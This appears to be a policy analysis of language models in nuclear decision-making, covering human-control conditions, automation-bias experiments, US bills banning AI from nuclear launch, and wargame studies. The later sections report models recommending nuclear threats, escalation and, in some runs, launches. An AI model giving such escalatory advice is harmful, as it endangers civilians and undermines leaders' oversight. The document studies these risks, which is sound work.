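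An outsider can't easily tell whether someone has these abilities. The following conditions cover much the same ground but are easier to test:

- Understanding: the person knows what the main claims rest on, and can compare them with at least one source that the AI system did not process.
- Choice: the person has the authority to refuse, has a workable alternative (which may be to wait), and would not face punishment just for overriding the machine.
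- Time: the person has long enough to make the comparison, ask questions and think about the consequences.

The point about punishment matters because, as Amoroso and colleagues note, an operator who overrides a system may be blamed if the override goes wrong, but can blame the system after following it. Together, the conditions should give the person a fair chance of deciding differently if the machine is wrong.

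### Six minutes, one summary and three options

Suppose a president has six minutes to decide on a nuclear strike, with one machine-written summary and three strike options. According to the summary, satellites and radars have detected four missiles heading for American missile fields. Reading the summary takes one minute and hearing the options takes two, which leaves three minutes for questions and the choice. The president has complete formal control, since nobody can launch without the president's order.

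The president does not meet the condition of understanding, because he or she can compare the summary only with the model's own explanation of it.

The president partly meets the condition of choice. The president can always reject all three options and do nothing, but if nobody has listed waiting, the president has to think of it without help. Amoroso and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is. They apply it to officers who review machine-made target lists, but it applies equally to a president reading a list of strike options.

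Three minutes is enough to ask whether the radar confirmed the launch independently, but only if someone on the call knows. It is not enough to trace a claim about the adversary's intentions back to the original intelligence reports. Small changes to the case make a large difference:

| Situation | Understanding | Choice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes, machine-written summary only | No | Partly | No |
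| Six minutes, with an officer on the call who can see the unfused sensor displays | Yes, for the missiles; no, for the adversary's intentions | Yes, if the officer also raises waiting | Barely |
| Two weeks, the same summary and no access to its sources | No | Yes | Yes, but with little to use it on |
| Six minutes, a summary written by human staff and no other source | No | Partly | No |

An officer at the sensor displays helps most, because they could tell the president within seconds that the radar screen was blank. Extra time helps little if nobody can check the summary.

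Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI will give leaders more time, as some hope, by detecting and assessing attacks faster, because somebody then has to check the result. Even a very accurate system can make a rare mistake, and its average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular alarm is false. If the system saves two minutes but a proper check takes three, the president either loses a minute or skips the check. The argument is sound but slightly overstated. Officers already spend time checking alarms, so only the extra checking that AI makes necessary should be subtracted from the time it saves.

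### Experiments on trust in machine advice

People do not readily notice a machine's mistakes, which increases the danger. In military settings, researchers have found both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or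 still in testing.

After advice from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Since the AI's suggestion would have matched the first answer about half the time, these rates probably understate how often people switched when the AI disagreed with them. People who had done badly in the practice rounds also changed their answers more often. These results are a little worrying for nuclear decisions, because a president has almost no practice at them and may well know only a moderate amount about AI.

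Military training may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the figures were about 8% and 18%. Cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. However, the cadets volunteered in return for a few bonus points and took the test three years after the public did, so training may not explain the whole difference.

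Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that distrust was more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they analysed suggests that they included rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so someone who was right and kept that answer would count as rejecting correct advice. Including those rounds would also make their figures for automation bias too low.

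Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel, where Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They ran two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that there was no sign of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

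Press reports from Gaza suggest otherwise. One anonymous source told journalists that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system had marked, and another said that superiors judged officers by how many targets they produced. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. On either account, the pressure came largely from the organisation. An experiment would not detect that pressure if its participants had no quota and no impatient superior.

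Other people may ignore the machine. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and asked them whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI labels on the objects, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels made no detectable difference. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Unlike a president warned of a missile, the cadets could also see for themselves whether the stranger had a rifle or a camera.

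The experiment closest to a nuclear conference is Christopher Whyte's *Bolts from the Blue*, summarised by the VCU Wilder School. Military and policy professionals worked through two large simulated crises without AI, with AI as a support tool, or with AI that had the authority to decide. They hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI had that authority, but behaved much as usual when it was only a support tool. If leaders react the same way, advisory AI, which governments have left open, is the use least likely to put them on their guard.

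None of these studies describes the adviser as a language model, so how far they apply is uncertain. An officer can question a language model, which might expose an error, but a fluent answer might also make the error more convincing. Another difference is that about half the suggestions in the aircraft task were wrong, whereas a real nuclear warning system might be right for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Officers could therefore find it hardest to doubt a nuclear adviser that almost never fails.

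Trusting a machine too little can also kill people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The nuclear equivalent would be a frightened leader dismissing a correct report that no attack was under way.

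### Slovic and Lin on speed, volume and numbing

Even a leader who trusts a machine exactly as much as it deserves may use its information badly. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that present AI systems could lead to nuclear war by amplifying weaknesses in human judgement, even without launching anything, recommending a strike or intending any harm.

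One weakness of human judgment is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. Slovic and Lin support this with surveys of nearly 3,000 Americans, reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants imagined that the United States could win a ground war with Iran, but that a nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner and without further American troop deaths. Among those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the war. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, among those told that it would kill 2 million.

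The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, so the comparison reduced numbing. But support for a nuclear strike of either size rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller one, which now looked moderate by comparison. Participants had accurate casualty figures throughout, so better information alone would not have solved the problem.

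Slovic and Lin also argue that AI will make things worse by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In their example, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during an exercise, and a worried official mistakes the exercise for real preparations. Leaders may then focus on immediate aims, such as saving troops, and neglect more distant consequences, such as ruined harvests and mass starvation. Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their own worst impulses.

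The surveys are good evidence of numbing, but they did not involve AI, and ordinary citizens answering a questionnaire may not behave like a president with advisers. The claim that AI makes numbing worse therefore rests on argument. The argument about speed is fairly convincing, because faster reports leave less time to reflect if officers feel they must act on each one. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association adds that speed may weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the decisions themselves. The argument about volume is weaker, since a language model can condense a hundred reports as easily as it can produce them.

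The result about comparing strikes may matter most for the president choosing among three options. If a model drafts a very large strike, a large one and a small one, the small one may look restrained even though the president would have rejected it if it were the only option. Human planners can create the same effect, but a model would let them produce more options, and faster.

### The comparison with human staff

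Presidents already depend on what their staff tell them, so defenders of AI can reply that it should be compared with this staff work, not with an ideal president who has seen everything. Human staff also have weaknesses. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) calls bias a critical but neglected factor in nuclear decisions, and uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. Numbing is also older than AI. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, Slovic and Lin quote the scientist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would have risked his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead.

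The experiments partly support this reply. Several of them included a human adviser for comparison, and they offer little evidence that soldiers believe machines more readily than they believe colleagues. West Point cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Israeli personnel trusted human officers more than AI.

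Trusting a model as much as a colleague is only as safe if the model's mistakes are as rare and as easy to catch. Independence matters for analysts as it does for sensors, because ten analysts who use the same model may all repeat its mistake, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation. The president can also ask an analyst what they saw and how they know, and the analyst may remember a detail left out of the written report.

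Near misses cannot show whether officers catch more errors when briefed by human staff or by a language model. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that AI has already brought two nuclear powers close to war, but false alarms also happened long before anyone used AI in this way. A controlled test would be more useful. Researchers could give two groups of officers the same simulated crisis, with human staff briefing one group and a language model briefing the other. They could plant the same errors in both briefings and count how many each group found in six minutes. No published experiment seems to have done this.

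The reply does rebut the view that AI would take away full control that presidents now have, because a president with six minutes and a single human-written summary does not have effective control either. This weakness in the present system is worrying, but it is a poor reason to add a new source of error before anyone has measured it.

### Whether "meaningful human control" can be defined

In its reply to the UN, Russia objected to terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" on the grounds that they lack a clear legal definition. The objection has some merit. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI tools in nuclear operations, and Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" without explaining what would make control meaningful.

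The three conditions partly meet this objection. A government could check its own procedures to see whether the decision-maker can reach an officer with unfused data, and whether someone must always present waiting as an option. It could set the minimum time by planting errors in exercises and measuring how long trained officers take to find them. Governments might disagree about how many errors officers should catch, but not about what the words mean. Understanding is the hardest condition to define in this way, because a leader may have access to a second source and never ask for it.

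The conditions cannot answer the legal part of the objection, because a term has no agreed meaning in international law until states agree on one. However, states accept vaguer terms elsewhere. As Shereshevsky notes, the laws of war prohibit "excessive" harm to civilians but give commanders broad discretion in judging it. Russia has also not defined the "decisive role" it promises for human judgement.

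Nuclear-armed governments might prefer a vague definition to a precise one. A government that accepted these conditions in full and wanted to be able to launch on warning might have to admit that its leader would lack effective control, with or without AI. Governments could more easily accept a relative standard, under which AI must not leave the decision-maker with less understanding, choice or time than before. That standard would not fix the weaknesses of current staff work, but it would rule out replacing separate sensor displays with a single combined verdict.

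## Laws and proposals that bar AI from launching nuclear weapons

No American law yet seems to forbid using AI to launch a nuclear weapon. Congress has enacted a statement of policy on the subject, President Biden issued a rule for federal agencies, and members of Congress have proposed several bans, one of which is in the pending annual defence bill. Small differences in wording matter because officials would have to apply these texts to particular systems. A ban on AI that decides to launch a weapon does not cover AI that carries out the launch, and a ban on either does not cover AI that picks the targets.

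### The 2023 bill

In spring 2023 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, and three House members from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It stated that "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon should not be made" by AI, as quoted in ScheerPost's *Bipartisan US Bill Aims to Prevent AI From Launching Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Its legally binding part would bar spending federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon with "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control", according to the American Institute of Physics' record of the bill, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023). The ban also covered selecting targets. Congress often restrains the military this way because officials cannot lawfully spend money on something it has excluded.

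MeriTalk reported that the bill's sponsors wanted to write the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's broad human-in-the-loop policy into law. The bill's spending ban was much narrower because it applied to autonomous weapons systems, a term that usually means weapons that can select and engage targets on their own once activated. A language model that summarises a warning or lists options is not a weapon, so it falls outside that definition. The bill did not advance beyond its introduction in the Senate, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

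### Biden's list of prohibited uses

Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, and the White House published a framework of detailed rules with it. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) explains that the framework required agencies to follow minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, though they could apply for an annual waiver. Other uses were prohibited with no waivers, including using AI to remove the human in the loop from critical work that informs or carries out the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

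The framework turned the Posture Review's promise into a rule for all the agencies involved in national security, not only the Pentagon. The rule prohibits removing the human but still allows AI to be added, so a model could rank the strike options as long as a person approved the ranking. The framework also permits intelligence reports based "solely" on AI output if the reader gets sufficient warning. That warning would help a president's advisers only if every analyst who quoted the report repeated it.

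It is unclear whether agencies still apply the framework. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, but that did not automatically end the memorandum, which is a separate document. Any president can withdraw a memorandum without Congress's approval. This uncertainty matters less for nuclear weapons than for other uses, because the Trump administration made a very similar promise in its 2026 report to the NPT conference. If the framework has lapsed, the main loss is the rule against waivers.

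### Section 1638, a policy and not a ban

Congress first legislated on the subject in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the act makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or a weakening of the principle that humans must act to execute the president's decisions.

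The section is law, but it forbids nothing. It uses "should" rather than the stronger "shall", and it contains no spending limit, reporting duty or penalty. Encode, which lobbied for the section, overstates its effect by describing it as a guarantee of human control. The text assumes that the president decides, and it seeks to preserve the human actions that follow.

Section 1638 includes a phrase about validating messages, and none of the later bans has a similar one. The phrase is useful because a machine could cause a launch without deciding anything, if it produced a false order that crews accepted as genuine. An official could cite section 1638 against letting a language model check whether an order was authentic.

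Encode credits Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, two sponsors of the 2023 bill, with championing the section in Congress. The section is a statement of policy rather than the ban on spending they had sought.

### Three bills of 2026

Several senators returned to outright bans in 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113, in March. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The bill would let the Secretary of Defense waive its separate ban on autonomous weapons for a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban.

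The ban's wording does not quite match the reason given for it. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines", but the ban covers executing a launch, which comes after the decision. The bill would therefore allow a model to tell the president to fire.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, would bar the Secretary of Defense from using "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". The ban would not cover carrying out that decision, so a model could write and send the order once the president had chosen to launch.

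It is less clear whether the Coons-Reed wording covers advice. Using AI "for" a decision could mean letting it decide or consulting it, and the sponsors have described the clause both ways. Their summary, the Office of Senator Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), describes it as prohibiting AI from "making the decision", while their press release, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), describes it as preventing the use of AI for "nuclear decision making". American nuclear doctrine counts assessment, review and consultation as decision-making, so the press release implies a much wider ban. The narrower meaning is more likely, because the same bill makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of AI, and sponsors who wanted to ban all advice would probably have written that explicitly.

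The bill also requires reviews and tests of military AI, but its exemptions include "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which could well describe an advisory language model that plans or summarises. The exemptions do not apply to the nuclear ban.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, goes furthest. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" or for "the selection of targets". The second ban would stop planners from letting a model choose targets even if officers checked every choice. It resembles the one Daryl Kimball proposed the following month.

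Under the bill, an official at the level of under secretary or above, or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve in writing any "high-consequence" application that the bill does not ban before it went into operation. The Pentagon would first have to test the system under realistic conditions, record the known ways it can fail and give operators clear procedures for overriding it. Congress would normally hear of a new category of use 15 days before it began, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

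The bill's definition of "high-consequence" includes "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", but only if the Secretary "designates" the use "under section 3". That wording seems broad enough to cover everything from warning satellites to the briefing of the president. However, the only nuclear uses that section 3 requires the Secretary to designate are target selection and the execution of a launch, both of which the bill bans anyway. A Secretary who wanted to avoid the approval process could therefore argue that a model summarising missile warnings did not have to be designated. The sponsors probably did not intend this loophole, and one more line in section 3 would close it.

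Gillibrand's bill would also require each high-consequence application to have an accountable person with suitable training, access to the information behind the system's important outputs, and the "authority and practical ability" to override it. These requirements come fairly close to understanding and choice, two of the conditions for effective control, but the bill sets no minimum time. It also requires access to that information only "to the extent technically feasible". It often isn't feasible to find out why a language model produced a particular sentence, so the exception would apply where the requirement matters most.

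The bill defines "frontier" AI models as general-purpose or other large-scale models that the Secretary designates as significant for national security. This would cover the leading language models if the Secretary designated them, but the nuclear ban does not use the definition. The definition determines which companies would have to report problems to the Pentagon, within 72 hours if someone steals a model or tampers with its training data, and within seven days if a model shows worrying behaviour such as deception.

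All three bills bind only the Department of Defense. The CIA and White House staff are not part of the department, so they could ask a language model whether to recommend a strike without breaching any of these bans.

### Where the fiscal 2027 defence bill stands

Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades, so the act is the most promising way to pass a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. The week before the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted its fiscal 2027 version, Slotkin expected her bill to be included in the base text, which both parties agree on in advance, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

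The committee, which finished on 10 June, mostly used the Coons-Reed bill instead. The committee's nuclear clause prohibits using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee added detonation to the Coons-Reed wording but left out Gillibrand's ban on targeting. The Coons-Reed bans cover the same three subjects as Slotkin's (nuclear launch, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons), so she did better than the committee's choice of bill suggests.

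Slotkin and Gillibrand voted against the bill as a whole, which the committee approved by 18 votes to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Their reasons may have been unrelated to AI. The Republican majority accepted the AI text, so the nuclear ban does not seem to divide the parties.

The war in Iran does divide them, and it has held up the whole bill. In mid-July, Senate Democrats blocked the committee's version to protest the war. The House passed its own version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill to it, which Senate leaders said lacked the votes to pass. On 23 July, senators withdrew the motion to take up the committee's version, the last action that BillTrack50 records.

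As of mid-October, only the committee had approved the Senate version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still urging Congress to include robust limits on military AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). There is no sign that the bill had become law by early December 2026. It is also unclear whether the House version contains a matching nuclear clause, and if it doesn't, negotiators could drop the Senate's. If Congress does not finish before its term ends on 3 January 2027, this bill and the three separate ones will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

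Passing the committee's text would not guarantee that the new rules were enforced well. The text relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check AI systems, but the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The text would also create a record of AI failures and near misses, which might eventually provide evidence of how often military AI goes wrong, though the nuclear cases would presumably stay secret.

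### Proposals from outside government

Civil society groups and scientists have mostly asked for international rules. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with the backing of more than 200 prominent people and several dozen organisations, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they will never allow. As one example, its organisers suggest that governments agree not to delegate nuclear launch authority, or "critical" command-and-control decisions, to AI systems. That is wider than a ban on launch alone, but the organisers do not define "critical", and neither do governments in their own promises. With less than a month left before the deadline, the nuclear-armed states have no such agreement.

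The Rome Declaration's proposed treaty would cover the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, which could include using AI for advice and warning. Kimball's proposal on targeting is narrower but much easier to apply, because officials can more easily determine whether a program selected a target than whether someone was reckless.

None of these three proposals or the six American texts names generative AI or language models in its nuclear clause. They refer to AI, machine learning, autonomy or software in general. The Senate committee's omission was probably not an oversight, because its bill uses "generative artificial intelligence" in the titles of two other sections, on workforce skills and the Pentagon's AI platform, according to the table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

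### One order, six wordings

Suppose the president has chosen a strike option during the emergency conference. A language model writes the order in the required format, an officer reads and signs it, and the launch crews compare the codes and turn their keys.

| Text | Status | Would it stop the model from drafting the order? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Markey-Lieu bill | Lapsed | No, because the model is not an autonomous weapons system |
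| 2024 Biden framework | Unclear whether still in force | No, as long as a human stays in the loop |
| Section 1638 | Law, but only a statement of policy | No, as long as humans still act and the codes still work |
| Slotkin bill | Pending | Unclear, because writing an order may not count as executing a launch |
| Gillibrand bill | Pending | Probably, because using AI "for the execution" of a launch seems to include preparing the order |
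| Coons-Reed bill and Senate committee text | Pending | No, because the president has already decided |

Only Gillibrand's bill would probably stop the model, and that depends on how a lawyer reads "execution". Oddly, the Coons-Reed ban would not apply even if the model wrote the wrong plan into the order and the officer missed it. The sponsors could reply that the error was an accident, so no AI had been used for a decision.

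### Naming the technology

A ban on "AI" will still apply when developers replace language models with something else, but it is unclear what counts as AI. Gillibrand and the Coons-Reed bill both use a definition from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. A language model that drafts an order fits this fairly well. But suppose planners have long used a program that assigns warheads to targets to destroy the most silos with the fewest weapons. That program also makes recommendations to meet a human objective. A lawyer could argue that it isn't AI, because the 2020 definition also requires the system to perceive its surroundings and build a model of them. If that argument failed, Gillibrand's targeting ban would prohibit a tool that nobody had considered dangerous.

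A ban on AI can also be too narrow. A simple automatic trigger, programmed to launch nuclear weapons if it lost contact with the capital and detected explosions, might not count as AI in court. The Coons-Reed bill deals with this by barring "autonomy" as well.

The 2023 bill relied on the concept of autonomy, which by itself is a poor guide to the risks from language models. A model that advises or drafts an order for signature is not autonomous in the bill's sense, because a person must still act before a launch. A government could therefore comply fully with a ban on autonomous launch even if models wrote everything the president read.

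A ban on "generative models" would cover the draft order but not old planning programs or infrared classifiers. It would suit a government that wanted to allow classifiers, but not language models, in early warning. But it could become outdated within a few years. A supplier might sell a system that assembles orders from stored phrases and claim that it generates nothing. Products also increasingly combine several kinds of software, so a planning program might use a language model for one step without the planner knowing.

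Such a ban could stay current without a new law if it let an official update the list of models it covers, as Gillibrand does for the reporting duties of frontier companies. However, the Secretary of Defense mainly controls Gillibrand's list. That would be a mistake for a nuclear ban, because the ban would restrain the Secretary, who could take a model off the list in order to use it.

A rule could also name the task instead of the technology. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima does this by requiring human control without mentioning AI. A more exact rule might bar software from writing or altering the content of a nuclear order, except by fixed rules that engineers can inspect. It would exclude the language model in the example but allow the software that converts a finished order into code, and lawyers would not need to decide whether either program was AI. The rule would also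 add little work, because the order is short enough for an officer to write without help.

Advice is harder to regulate this way. A rule that no software may inform the president would also ban radar displays, so drafters would have to specify which software they meant, and they would again face the problem of naming the technology. They could bar "any system that composes assessments or recommendations in open-ended language" and list language models only as an example. That wording would probably take longer to become outdated than "generative models", and it would not cover sensors or classifiers. It would also prohibit a lot of help that some planners want, which may be why no senator has proposed it.

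## Are language models unfit to advise on nuclear use?

A ban on AI advice about nuclear weapons would be easiest to defend if the advice were bad. The argument that it is bad, and will stay bad, has five premises:

1. Language models recommend escalation (steps that make a conflict more violent or more dangerous) too readily.
2. Their advice shifts with the wording or language of the question, even when the facts stay the same.
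3. Their errors are hard to detect.
4. No real cases exist to train or test them on.
5. These faults will not fade as models improve.

Without the premise about future models, the argument supports only waiting for better models. A stronger version is that models are uniquely unfit, meaning worse than the human staff or older software that would otherwise do the work. Few experimenters have made the comparisons needed to support that version.

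"Too readily" also needs a standard. A reasonable one is that a model escalates too readily if it recommends threatening or using nuclear weapons when competent human advisers with the same information would not.

### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), the study that started this debate, tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2-Chat as leaders of imaginary countries. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight nations with different histories and aims. Over 14 simulated days, they chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each simulation started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

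All five models escalated to some degree, often unpredictably. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was also the only one not further trained on people's ratings of its answers, so that training probably reduces escalation.

The scoring affects how alarming the results look. Elbaum and Panter (2025), who reused the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that an action could score from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack, so it takes 30 peaceful steps to offset one nuclear attack. That may be a fair moral judgement, but it lets a few rare events dominate an average. A language model also wrote the daily summaries, so some of the escalation may have come from that model instead of the players.

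Max Lamparth and colleagues made the more useful comparison in 2024, between language models and national-security experts responding to a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say more cautiously that the models could be more aggressive, and note that the game had no nuclear options. The study therefore supports a general worry about escalation but provides little evidence about nuclear advice, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

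### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 options, described in words without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

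Payne scored the options afterwards on a scale that put tactical nuclear use (smaller strikes, usually on military targets) at 450, threats of strategic strikes at 850 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached these levels.

| Model | 450 or above | 850 or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
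| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes all-out wars that the models did not choose. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

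GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. That is worrying in an adviser to a president who may have ten minutes to decide. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. But restraint did not always work. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models, partly because opponents learned that it would not respond to escalation. An adviser can be too cautious as well as too aggressive, but most of these studies measure only aggression.

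The study's best-known figure, tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, may be too high. Payne counted every action scored at 450 or above, which includes threatening a strategic strike, scored at 850 although nothing is fired. In one game Claude chose that threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". King's College London's own press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes the 95% as threats. Threatening to destroy a country is also alarming, but a president would want to know whether an adviser was recommending a threat or a strike.

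### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" and that the concern was models shaping the discussion among human strategists (Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026)). A model that advises a president can set out doubts and alternatives, whereas one that plays a president has to act, often in character. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable in the briefing, for example, and in some scenarios told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

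Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, tested advice more directly. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers asked eight models what a named country should do, repeating each question five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

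The models were far more restrained than in Payne's games. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, and nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

The format is artificial because a model could not ask for more intelligence, consult allies or send a private message to the adversary. In a small sample, the researchers let models reject all the listed options, and the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the subjects tested, only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed had a nuclear element. The researchers did not put the questions to human experts, so nobody can say whether 8% or 23% is too high.

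*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) also had models act as advisers but got very different results. The model advises Alpha, a fictional country with nuclear weapons, against Beta, which has none and cannot retaliate. After nine fixed rounds of rising tension, the model recommends one last move. A launch guarantees victory. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians or ethics. Even when Alpha was certain to win without a launch, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 recommended one in all 30 of their English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did in that situation, though it recommended a launch in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing.

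GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, which allows a rough comparison:

| Test | GPT-5.2's role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | National leader | Reached 450 in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | National leader | Reached 450 in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Adviser in a board game | Recommended a launch in 100% of runs |

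The role can't explain these differences, because GPT-5.2 was an adviser in both the test with the most restrained results and one of the two with the most extreme. The instructions probably matter more.

### Whether models escalate too readily

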